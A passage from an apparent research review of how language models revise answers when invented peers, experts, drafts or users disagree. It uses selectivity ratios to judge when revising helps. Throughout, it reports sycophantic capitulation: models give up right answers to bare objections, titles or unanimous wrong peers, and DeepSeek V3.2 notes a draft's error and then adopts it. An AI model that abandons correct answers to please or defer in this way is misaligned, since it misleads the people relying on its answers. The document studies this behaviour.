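The responses relative to ideal all come from trials with the first answer hidden. When Gemma 3 12B could see its answer, it still overreacted to opposing advice, by a factor of about 2.0, but the boost from seeing the answer offset much of this. In the example above, a 34-point drop from the advice and a 21-point rise from seeing the answer would leave the model at 67%, close to the correct 63%. A model can therefore appear well calibrated because two errors cancel. For GPT-4o, the boost was too small to compensate. Its confidence in its first answer ended well below the ideal, and it switched almost as often with the answer visible as with it hidden.

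Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential, but argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain the results. They reason that sycophancy should also make models respond too strongly to agreement, and that models were less likely to change their own answers when they could see them.

More confident answers changed less often. Gemma's confidence also separated correct answers from wrong ones, so its correct answers probably changed less often too. Confident answers changed less even when the adviser's answer was blank, so part of the pattern has nothing to do with peers. After a blank, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. An experimenter who ignored this drift could mistake changes in about a third of GPT-4o's hidden answers for responses to advice.

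These experiments cannot show what happens among real peers, because the adviser opposed Gemma as often when it was right as when it was wrong. A real adviser with 90% accuracy would disagree mostly when Gemma was wrong. The models are also old, and newer ones may weigh advice differently.

### Susceptibility in simulated discussions

Researchers who simulate discussions usually fit a mathematical model to the whole exchange. A common choice is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds to DeGroot averaging a constant pull back towards each agent's initial opinion:

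next opinion = S × (weighted average of everyone's latest opinions) + (1 − S) × initial opinion

S is the agent's susceptibility. It differs from the social weight because the weighted average includes the agent's own latest opinion. An agent with S = 1 can still move slowly if it gives most of the weight to that opinion.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five copies of a model discuss an invented person named Noah for 20 rounds. The prompt assigned each copy a starting attitude, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a separate program scored the sentiment of every message. The last column below is susceptibility multiplied by the share of weight given to other agents, a rough estimate of how much peers influence each round's opinion.

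| Model | Susceptibility S | Share given to own latest opinion | Approximate weight on peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Large | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

By these figures, all five models depend heavily on their peers, though the differences between them are less reliable. Mistral Large had the highest susceptibility but also the worst fit to the equation. When He and colleagues put one copy of each model into a mixed group, Mistral Large became the least susceptible, at 0.86, and GPT-4o mini rose to almost 1. Susceptibility may therefore depend as much on the other agents in the group and the starting positions as on the model. Because no answer about Noah is right or wrong, the figures cannot show whether accurate agents resist influence.

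People typically give others less weight. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues had 600 people repeatedly estimate a temperature in groups of four. People closed about 0.27 of the gap to their peers in each round, or about 0.50 when the researchers added small random errors to the numbers they saw. More confident people gave their peers less weight. In a business advice experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people closed an average of 0.44 of the gap to a human expert's forecast.

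### Why the measurements differ so much

Instructions are one likely reason for the high figures. In every round, He and colleagues told the models to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions. A model that follows this instruction will move towards its peers whether or not it has any reason to doubt itself. Liu and colleagues instead gave agents fixed personas and a prompt that explicitly anchored them to their initial beliefs, and the median weight on others was 0.25. The two studies also used different tasks, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of the prompt, but researchers can clearly make an agent stubborn or pliable through its prompt. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) makes stubbornness an adjustable number, which the researchers could later recover from the agents' conversations.

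Whether a model can see its first answer also affects how far it moves, as GPT-4o's drift rates show. With the same model and peers, revisions will be smaller in an experiment that keeps the model's answer in the conversation than in one that starts a fresh conversation.

A persona can affect how an agent revises its answers even if the persona's description doesn't mention revision. In each of the 991 simulations in Bin Tareaf (2026), *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, 100 agents with assigned personalities argued about politics on a simulated social network. Societies with more varied personalities kept a wider spread of opinions. Bin Tareaf also asked agents for opinions and numerical estimates in private. An agent may echo its neighbours in a post without changing its private estimate, so private estimates and public messages can suggest very different social weights.

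A model can also be pulled towards its default opinion on a topic, whatever starting position it was assigned, and this can look like peer influence. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted several equations to discussions among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Adding this pull to the equations cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. If a model is assigned a position far from its default, and its peers happen to be near that default, it will appear to follow them while mostly returning to what it would have said anyway.

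### Crowds of models that never talk

The gain from simply pooling models' answers is a baseline for judging what exchange adds. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) showed photographs to GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 and asked for a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price, with 100 items of each kind. No model saw another's answer. The median of the three models' answers beat 68% of individual guesses on average, similar to the 65% that an earlier study found for human crowds. No single model was the best on every task.

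For people and objects, each model also answered 75 times per photograph, with varying amounts of randomness. Pooling these extra answers did not significantly improve on one answer from each model. Repetition has limits because averaging reduces the scatter in a model's answers but not the error in its usual answer. For example, if a model's usual answer has a squared error of 9 and its individual answers scatter around it with a variance of 1, a single answer has an expected squared error of 10, and the average of 75 answers still has 9.01.

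Copies of a model therefore make poor peers, as the jar experiment also suggested. In an initial analysis, Talebirad and colleagues also gave more weight to answers in which the model was more confident, as measured by the probabilities of the words it produced. This was not significantly better than weighting all answers equally. Confidence works well for choosing between two latitudes, but it may be a weaker guide to the accuracy of an open-ended estimate.

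### How to test the link directly

A direct test would start with several hundred numerical questions whose answers the models are unlikely to have memorised, such as counts of objects in new photographs. Each model would first answer in a separate conversation, without an assigned attitude or persona, before seeing the other models' answers.

Next, each model would see the average of real answers from its peers and estimate again. Showing only numbers would keep the test close to the human experiments and prevent a peer's persuasive explanation from influencing the model. The prompt should allow the model to keep or change its answer without encouraging either. Researchers should run the test with first answers visible and again with them hidden, because that choice affected Gemma so much.

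The control is the same second prompt with the peers' number left blank. Without it, larger errors could be followed by larger revisions, as expected, simply because the model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose its answers to one question scatter around 150, which is also the truth. A second attempt will probably land about 50 higher if the first answer was 100, but only about 5 higher if it was 145, even if the model has seen nobody else's answer.

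The equation that Salahshour and colleagues used to separate the pull of evidence from the pull of peers suggests how to remove this effect. With the model's solo answer in place of their evidence, it becomes

change = d × (solo answer − first answer) + w × (peers' answer − first answer)

The solo answer is the model's average answer in the control, and w is the social weight after allowing for drift. Suppose the first answer is 100, the peers' average is 200 and the second answer is 160. The apparent social weight is 0.6. If the solo answer is 150, d is 1 and the peers account for only 10 of the 60 points the model moved, so w is 0.1.

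Fitting this equation across many trials also avoids a problem with calculating a ratio for each answer, which is that random changes can produce large ratios when the gap is small. If a model says 100 and its peers say 102, a random change of 4 becomes a social weight of 2. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* handles this by excluding gaps below five units and limiting each ratio to between 0 and 1. That limit would be a mistake with language models, because it would record a move away from peers as no move at all, and Dhayalkar found that small models sometimes move away.

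Researchers can also control the distance between a first answer and the peers' average better with language models than with the statistical adjustment used for people. They can restart the same model from the same first answer as often as needed. In one run they could show it peers whose average is 40% higher than its answer, and in another, peers whose average is 40% lower. Across questions, accurate and inaccurate first answers would then face gaps of the same relative size, on both sides of the truth. Peers chosen this way have less typical answers, so the test also needs runs with randomly drawn peers.

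Analysis within one model should be separate from comparison across models, because the two can give opposite results. Suppose model A has errors of 10 and 20 on two questions and closes 60% and 80% of the gap between its answers and its peers'. Model B has errors of 30 and 40 and closes 10% and 30%. Each model moves further on the question where it is more wrong, so its revisions help show which of its own answers to trust. But B is less accurate than A and moves less, so someone who took smaller revisions as a sign of the better model would wrongly trust B.

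Testing whether more accurate models move less also requires many models. Three models give only three data points, however many thousands of answers each produces. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that a researcher can make any true difference look statistically significant by generating more answers. The effective sample size is the number of questions when analyzing one model, and the number of models when comparing them. Each analysis should also include both copies of the model and different models as peers.

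Finally, the test should compare revision size with the spread of a model's answers when it works alone, which the control runs already provide. If that spread predicts the model's errors just as well, there is no need to show the model its peers' answers to find out when to trust it.

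## Do language models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones?

Language models usually give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but rarely by enough to make revising worthwhile, because a model that starts with mostly right answers has many of them to lose. Even when revising makes a model's final answers worse, seeing which answers it changed can help an observer find its mistakes.

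### One first answer, three ways of asking again

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) measured how often models change right and wrong answers on 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law. Each question came with an excerpt that was supposed to settle it, such as the abstract of a study or part of a contract.

A model first answered from the excerpt, and the researchers then continued from that answer in three separate conversations. Under neutral reflection, they only asked the model to reconsider the question. Under anonymous disagreement, they also told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer. Under expert disagreement, they added that this assistant specialised in the subject. The researchers had invented the other assistant, which always contradicted the model and never gave a reason.

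Neutral reflection measures drift, so comparing it with the other two conversations shows the effect of the disagreement itself. Comparing expert with anonymous disagreement shows the effect of the word "specialised", but only approximately, because the prompts also differed in how much filler text they contained.

### The break-even rule

Let a be the model's initial accuracy, h the rate at which it changes right answers, and b the rate at which it changes wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, every right answer that changes becomes wrong and every wrong answer that changes becomes right. The model loses a share ah of all questions and gains a share (1 − a)b, so

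change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if (1 − a)b is larger than ah. Dividing both by (1 − a)h gives

b / h > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the selectivity ratio. The right side is the number of right answers the model starts with for each wrong one. This number rises from 1 at 50% accuracy to 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so a more accurate model has to be more selective.

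With more than two options, the requirement is stricter because a model can swap one wrong answer for another. If a share q of the changed wrong answers become correct, the ratio has to exceed a / ((1 − a)q). For a model with 90% accuracy and q = 0.5, it has to exceed 18 instead of 9. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) use similar accounting for models that revise their own work without peers.

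Under expert disagreement, the nine models that Tang and Lin tested performed as follows.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Selectivity ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
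| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

The last four models are newer and answered only 250 questions under a somewhat different prompt, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of the first five. All nine changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but for eight of them the ratio was too low to prevent a loss of accuracy. The first five lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points.

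Only Claude Opus 4.8 passed the threshold, with seven changes in 249 questions, three harmful and four beneficial. It changed exactly the same shares of right and wrong answers under neutral reflection, so the peer's disagreement had no visible effect on it. Passing the threshold is therefore not evidence of how well it uses a peer's disagreement.

Some of the other models' losses also came from being asked again. By the break-even formula, Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 4 points from neutral reflection alone, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about 3.6. Models can change many more answers this way on harder questions. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), they changed 37% of their answers to a demanding multiple-choice test after reflecting without any peers. Of the answers that changed when the models saw their peers' positions, 55% also changed when the models reflected alone. Models changed more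 answers when explicitly asked to reconsider (16.7%) than when neutrally asked to answer again (8.8%).

Claude Sonnet 4 was the one clear case of a model giving up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Under anonymous disagreement, it changed 22.0% of its right answers and 16.1% of its wrong ones. In the same condition, Llama 3.1 8B changed 57.7% of its wrong answers and 10.1% of its right ones, a ratio of 5.7, which was enough to gain about 1.4 points. With the expert label, Llama gave up more right answers, which turned the gain into a loss.

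### A useful warning and a bad correction

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. After hearing disagreement, it changes 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

| | Kept | Changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong at first | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Share right at first | 91.4% | 69.2% | 90.0% |

The model loses 45 right answers and gains 20, so its accuracy falls by 2.5 points, to 87.5%. Its selectivity ratio is 4, and it needed 9 to break even. A change is still some evidence that the original answer was wrong, because the answers the model kept were right 91.4% of the time, while those it changed had been right only 69.2% of the time.

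An observer could use that information without accepting the new answers. Keeping all the first answers preserves the 90% accuracy, and the changes show where to look for mistakes, because 31% of the first answers that the model changed were wrong, compared with 10% of all first answers. But the observer would still miss 80 of the 100 errors, because the model kept those answers.

The AUROC measures how good the warning is. For a signal with only two values, such as kept or changed, it equals

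0.5 + (b − h) / 2

which is 0.575 in the example. Applied to the expert-disagreement figures above, the formula gives 0.77 for Mistral 7B and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other seven models fall between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing.

Mistral lost accuracy and Claude Opus 4.8 gained it, but Mistral's changes were a much better sign of which answers had been wrong. How well changes reveal mistakes depends on the difference between the rates at which a model changes wrong and right answers, whereas their effect on accuracy depends on the ratio of those rates and on how many answers were right to begin with. Claude Opus 4.8 changed so few answers, right or wrong, that an observer would learn little from its changes.

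For Mistral and Llama, revision size separated wrong answers from right ones better after disagreement than after neutral reflection, in which the model was asked the question again. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for Mistral and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Llama. The three proprietary models in the main test gained between 0.02 and 0.04. For GPT-5.6-terra, the AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.55, though that estimate rests on only 27 wrong answers.

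A model's initial answer also affected whether it changed. Under expert disagreement, GPT-4o mini changed 26.7% of its "yes" answers and 5.3% of its "no" answers, while Mistral changed 11.9% of its "yes" answers and 32.0% of its "no" answers. If GPT-4o mini answers "yes", Mistral answers "no" and only GPT-4o mini changes its answer, that may reflect a tendency to change "yes" answers rather than uncertainty about the question.

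### A better peer lowers the threshold

Tang and Lin's invented critic always contradicted the model. When GPT-4o mini was right 87% of the time, the critic was therefore right only 13% of the time, and almost any tendency to defer to it lowered the model's accuracy.

Suppose instead that a peer is right with probability p and that its errors are independent of the model's. The two disagree while the model is right on a share a(1 − p) of questions, and disagree while it is wrong on a share (1 − a)p. If the model revises only when they disagree, it gains accuracy when

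b / h > a / (1 − a) × (1 − p) / p

where b and h are now the rates at which it gives way to disagreement. For a model with 90% accuracy, the required ratio is 9 if the peer tosses a coin, 3.9 if the peer is right 70% of the time, and 1 if the peer is as accurate as the model. Tang and Lin's threshold is therefore the same as the one for a peer that guesses.

By this formula, GPT-4o mini's ratio of 1.7 would be good enough with an independent peer that was right more than about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would need a peer that was right about 84% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B about 55%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the models would give up their answers at the same rates on the questions where such a peer disagreed, and that the peer would not share their mistakes.

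The losses in Tang and Lin's experiment show that these models cannot reliably tell a mistaken objection from a valid one when the objection comes without a reason, but they do not show that exchanging answers with capable peers lowers accuracy.

### Expert labels and arguments

The number of answers a model changes is a poor measure of harm, because a label can affect how often a model revises without affecting its accuracy as expected. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the expert label raised the share of answers that GPT-4o mini changed by 6.9 points and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 2.6 points more of its answers, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 1.9 points fewer and was 2.4 points more accurate.

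In a more controlled version, both sources gave the same two-sentence argument, with no filler. The label still raised the rate of answer changes by 4.4 to 5.6 points for GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the four newer models together, the increase was 2.0 points.

Deferring to an expert can be sensible because a specialist is more likely to be right, and the models did respond to information about reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 7.8% of the time with the original prompt, 1.4% when the prompt included a warning that the specialist might be wrong, and 8.8% when it included a statement that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly. But the specialist in this experiment was not as accurate as described.

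The models could judge the arguments they saw, and they followed those for the right answer more often than those for the wrong one. Faced with an expert's argument, GPT-4o mini abandoned 66.7% of its wrong answers and 28.1% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.4, still far below the 10.9 it needed on those questions. Claude Opus 4.8 abandoned 22.2% of its wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones, a ratio of 4.4, which no longer passed its threshold of 8.2. These prompts did not show the models their first answers, which may have made the models easier to sway. Tang and Lin also told models to revise only if the excerpt supported the change, but this instruction helped less when the expert gave an argument.

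### When six peers agree

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) looked at groups instead of single critics. They gave four small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 2,500 multiple-choice questions on logic, science and general knowledge. After answering, each model read one-line answers from six invented peers and then answered again while still able to see its first answer.

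The peers were unanimously right, unanimously wrong or mixed. In the mixed condition, three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table lists how often models changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones.

| Model | Harmful revisions, mixed peers | Harmful revisions, all peers wrong | Beneficial revisions, mixed peers | Beneficial revisions, all peers right |
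|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The rate of harmful revisions rose by 47 points when peers all gave a wrong answer, while the rate of beneficial revisions rose by only 19 points when peers all gave the right one.

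The choice of baseline exaggerates that contrast. The mixed peers already favoured the correct answer by three votes to one over any rival, so harmful revisions started lower and beneficial ones higher than they otherwise would have. The effect is clearest in Qwen, whose harmful revisions rose by 91 points and beneficial ones by 43, although it ended up following unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. For the four models together, the final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer than the increases suggest. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the questions a model first got wrong are harder, as Qu and colleagues point out.

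The condition with unanimous wrong peers is the most worrying for an observer, because a change of answer didn't indicate whether the first answer had been right. The models changed 62.9% of their right answers and 63.0% of all their answers, so they must have changed wrong answers at almost the same rate, giving a selectivity ratio of about 1. Of the wrong answers, 56.8% moved to the wrong option that the peers had agreed on, so a shared mistake can hide differences in what the members of a group originally knew.

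Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "research director" raised harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. Qu and colleagues also increased the number of titled peers from one to five, and models adopted the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. This test does not isolate the effect of the titles, because the untitled peers always gave the opposing answer. Each added title also switched one peer to the titled peers' answer, so that answer went from a minority of one against five to a majority of five against one.

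Asking the models to reason step by step made them harder to influence in both directions. Harmful revisions fell from 63.9% to 36.5% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, but beneficial revisions also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%, when all the peers gave the right answer. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model that has written out its reasoning tends to stick with it, even when the reasoning is wrong.

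Asking the models to reflect on their second answer had a similar effect, reducing harmful revisions to 41.2% and beneficial ones to 33.4%. Reflection reversed 47.9% of the harmful revisions but only 29.8% of the beneficial ones, so the models had some ability to recognise a bad change after making it.

A model's confidence does not reliably show whether a revision was harmful. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the models reported about half a point less confidence on a ten-point scale after harmful revisions. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measured confidence by the probabilities that models assigned to the options. When a model gave up a right answer, the probability of the wrong option promoted by the prompt rose from 0.06 to about 0.85. Confidence before the exchange also only weakly predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62. If confident answers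 are nearly as likely to change as doubtful ones, the main reason to expect accurate answers to survive disagreement does not hold.

### A draft with its conclusion reversed

The experiments so far used invented peers. In many working systems, one model drafts an answer and a second model finalises it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, using real drafts from GPT-4o mini. They gave the second model evidence of its own, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database, and compared its answers with and without the draft.

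On questions the second model could answer correctly alone, the draft led it to a wrong answer in 297 of 2,667 cases (11.1%). The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. The drafts also corrected mistakes, and adding up the counts for four of the five question sets gives each model's net gain or loss in correct answers.

| Second model | Accuracy without the draft | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | Net change (points) |
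|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 43 of 361 | 74 of 269 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62% | 50 of 388 | 72 of 242 | +3.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 76 of 455 | 27 of 175 | −7.8 |
| GLM-5 | 77% | 54 of 483 | 12 of 147 | −6.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 51 of 497 | 17 of 133 | −5.4 |

Seeing the drafts made the two weakest models more accurate and the three strongest less accurate. All five abandoned a similar share of their right answers, between 10% and 17%, but the stronger models had more right answers to begin with. The stronger models also corrected a smaller share of their mistakes, probably because the drafts came from a weaker model that was right on only 56% of these questions and rarely on the ones they had missed.

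To find out what made a draft persuasive, Gong and colleagues rewrote drafts to change the conclusion from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while keeping the format and most of the facts. With GPT-4o mini as the second model, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, changed as follows.

| Original draft | No draft shown | Original draft shown | Reversed draft shown |
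|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |

The model's answers followed the draft's conclusion, even though the passages were the same in every case. In all 11 combinations of models and tasks tested this way, corrupting a right conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it.

A full rewrite changes some of the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so the researchers also tried a much smaller edit. They replaced only the final answer in a correct draft and at most one sentence stating it, so the draft's reasoning supported one answer while its last line gave another. GPT-4o mini still abandoned 12 of 48 right answers on one set of questions and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA, and DeepSeek V3.2 did much the same. Kimi K2.6 abandoned only 3 of 49 and 2 of 83. On database queries, the edit had almost no effect on any of the three models.

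Drift cannot explain these results. On the database task, GPT-4o mini turned 17 right answers wrong after seeing the draft, but only 2 when it had a second attempt without one. Letting the second model answer before it saw the draft did not help. Describing the draft as unverified output from a tool, instead of a teammate's work, made no detectable difference. This contrasts with the effect of expert labels, perhaps because a full draft gives a model much more information than a bare answer and a title.

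In 77 of the 82 harmful cases examined, the model adopted the draft's wrong answer rather than making a different mistake. One question asked which of two directors was from the United States, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek V3.2 answered correctly without the draft, but when it saw the draft, it wrote that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang" and then chose Wang for consistency. This is sycophantic capitulation, since the model noticed the problem with the wrong answer before adopting it.

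### Right and wrong suggestions from a user

In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) compared ten models on multiple-choice questions in which a user suggested a different answer. The user proposed the correct option whenever the model was wrong and an incorrect one whenever it was right. As in Tang and Lin's experiment, objections were valid only when the model was wrong, so the same break-even rule applies.

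Nee and colleagues define "selectivity" as the rate at which a model accepts right suggestions minus the rate at which it abandons right answers after wrong suggestions. GPT-4o had the highest selectivity, 71.6 points, because it accepted 79.9% of right suggestions and gave in to only 8.3% of wrong ones. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, followed every suggestion, right or wrong, so its selectivity was zero. Gemma 3 4B had negative selectivity, accepting 35.8% of right suggestions but abandoning 49.9% of its right answers after wrong ones.

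The ratio of the rates, unlike their difference, shows which models would have gained accuracy by revising. GPT-4o had a ratio of 9.6 and needed only 5.0 given its initial accuracy of 83.3%, so revising would have raised its score by about 6 points. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also exceeded the ratios they needed, but the other seven models did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ratio, 12.6, but needed about 20 because 95.3% of its initial answers were right.

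Claude 3.5 Haiku's changes were informative, but they would have lowered its score by nearly 8 points. It accepted 99.8% of right suggestions and 47.6% of wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of at least 0.76.

The same model can look selective in one experiment and easily swayed in another. GPT-4o mini was well above its threshold when a user proposed an answer, but it lost 11 points when an expert assistant contradicted it. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model nearly reached its threshold against the expert, with a ratio of 5.8, but its ratio was only 1.2 with the user's suggestions. The experiments used different questions, prompts and sources, so these comparisons do not show which difference mattered.

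Which models change their answers most may depend on how the objection is worded. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how far user pushback moved ten models' verdicts on moral questions. How susceptible a model was to a user who stated the opposite opinion was unrelated to how susceptible it was to one who merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in a control without pushback when the user stated an opinion with fair confidence, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22. These questions had no agreed right answer, so the figures don't show whether models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Still, it would be unwise to infer correctness from revisions using a ratio measured with different wording.

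## Does holding firm show knowledge or stubbornness?

Holding firm under challenge is evidence that a model's answer is right only if the model is more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. Many models don't meet this condition, because some hardly ever change an answer and others change almost any answer when someone objects.

A challenge can end in four ways.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
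|---|---|---|
| Right at first | Firmness that may come from knowledge | Sycophantic capitulation, unless it had a good reason to change |
| Wrong at first | Stubbornness, if it had good evidence against the answer | A chance of correction |

An observer without an answer key can see the column but not the row. To infer one from the other, the observer needs the rates at which the model changes right answers (h) and wrong answers (b):

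odds that a kept answer is right = initial odds × (1 − h) / (1 − b)

odds that a changed answer was right = initial odds × h / b

If a model never changes an answer, the fraction in the first formula is 1, so keeping an answer doesn't affect the odds that it is right. If the model always changes its answer, the fraction in the second formula is 1, so a change doesn't affect those odds either. For any model that changes right and wrong answers at the same rate, neither keeping nor changing an answer affects the odds.

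Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. Model A changes 2% of its right answers and 4% of its wrong ones, while model B changes 30% and 65%. Both are about twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, with selectivity ratios of 2 and 2.2. But when A keeps an answer, the chance that it is right rises only from 80% to 80.3%, while for B it rises to 89%. If both keep their answers, B's is more likely to be right, even though A changes its answers far less often.

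### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another, without giving a reason.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
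|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 started with almost the same number of right answers. Claude kept far more of them after "Are you sure?", and GPT-5.2 kept far more after "You are wrong!". Ranking the two models' knowledge by their firmness would therefore give opposite orders depending on the wording. Each model has a general tendency to change its answers in response to a given phrase, and that tendency can easily outweigh any difference in knowledge. An observer therefore has to compare a model's reaction with its usual reaction to the same phrase.

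Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the ideal. When asked "Are you sure?", it abandoned 1% of its right answers and corrected 23% of its wrong ones, although it had only 31 wrong answers and corrected 7. Llama 4 Scout abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 9% of its wrong ones.

The counts leave out wrong answers that became different wrong answers, so they don't show how many wrong answers GPT-5.2 kept after "Are you sure?" It kept 61 right answers and between 0 and 61 wrong ones, so between 50% and 100% of the answers it kept were right. Saadat and Nemzer also ran no control without a challenge, so some answers may have changed even without one.

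Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 100. They calculated a score by adding the stated confidence for right answers, subtracting it for wrong ones and averaging over all questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.0, which they read as good calibration. But a model with 169 right answers would also score 69.0 if it gave a confidence of 100 every time. The score depends mostly on accuracy, so it cannot show whether Gemini was less confident when it was wrong.

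### Firmer without knowing more

A model can become firmer without becoming more accurate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures an answer's "gap", the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is than a rival option. The "push" is the amount by which a suggestion shrinks this gap. The suggested option can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

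Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2. An answer with a gap of 3 starts out about 20 times as probable as its rival and is still 2.7 times as probable after the suggestion, so the model keeps it. An answer with a gap of 1.5 becomes less probable than its rival, so the model switches. The model changes only the second answer, even though the suggestion reduces both gaps by the same amount.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. Post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant, made the typical gap 2 to 20 times as large, but accuracy moved by only a few points on three of the four question sets. Larger gaps protect wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions, so a model that changes its answers less often than another may not know more.

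In conversation, a model's certainty can also fail to predict whether it will keep its answer. When a user responded to a correct answer by suggesting a wrong option ("I think the answer is B"), most of the post-trained models gave up answers they were more certain of nearly as readily as those they were less certain of. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, abandoned every answer in the fifth of questions where its gap was largest. The exception was Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

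How firmly a model holds to its answer also depends on the format, as Kumaran and colleagues found when they hid a model's first answer from it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions, objected to their answers without giving a reason, and varied how much they could write before answering again. When OLMo 2 had to answer at once, it never changed its answer. When it could write a full reply first, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

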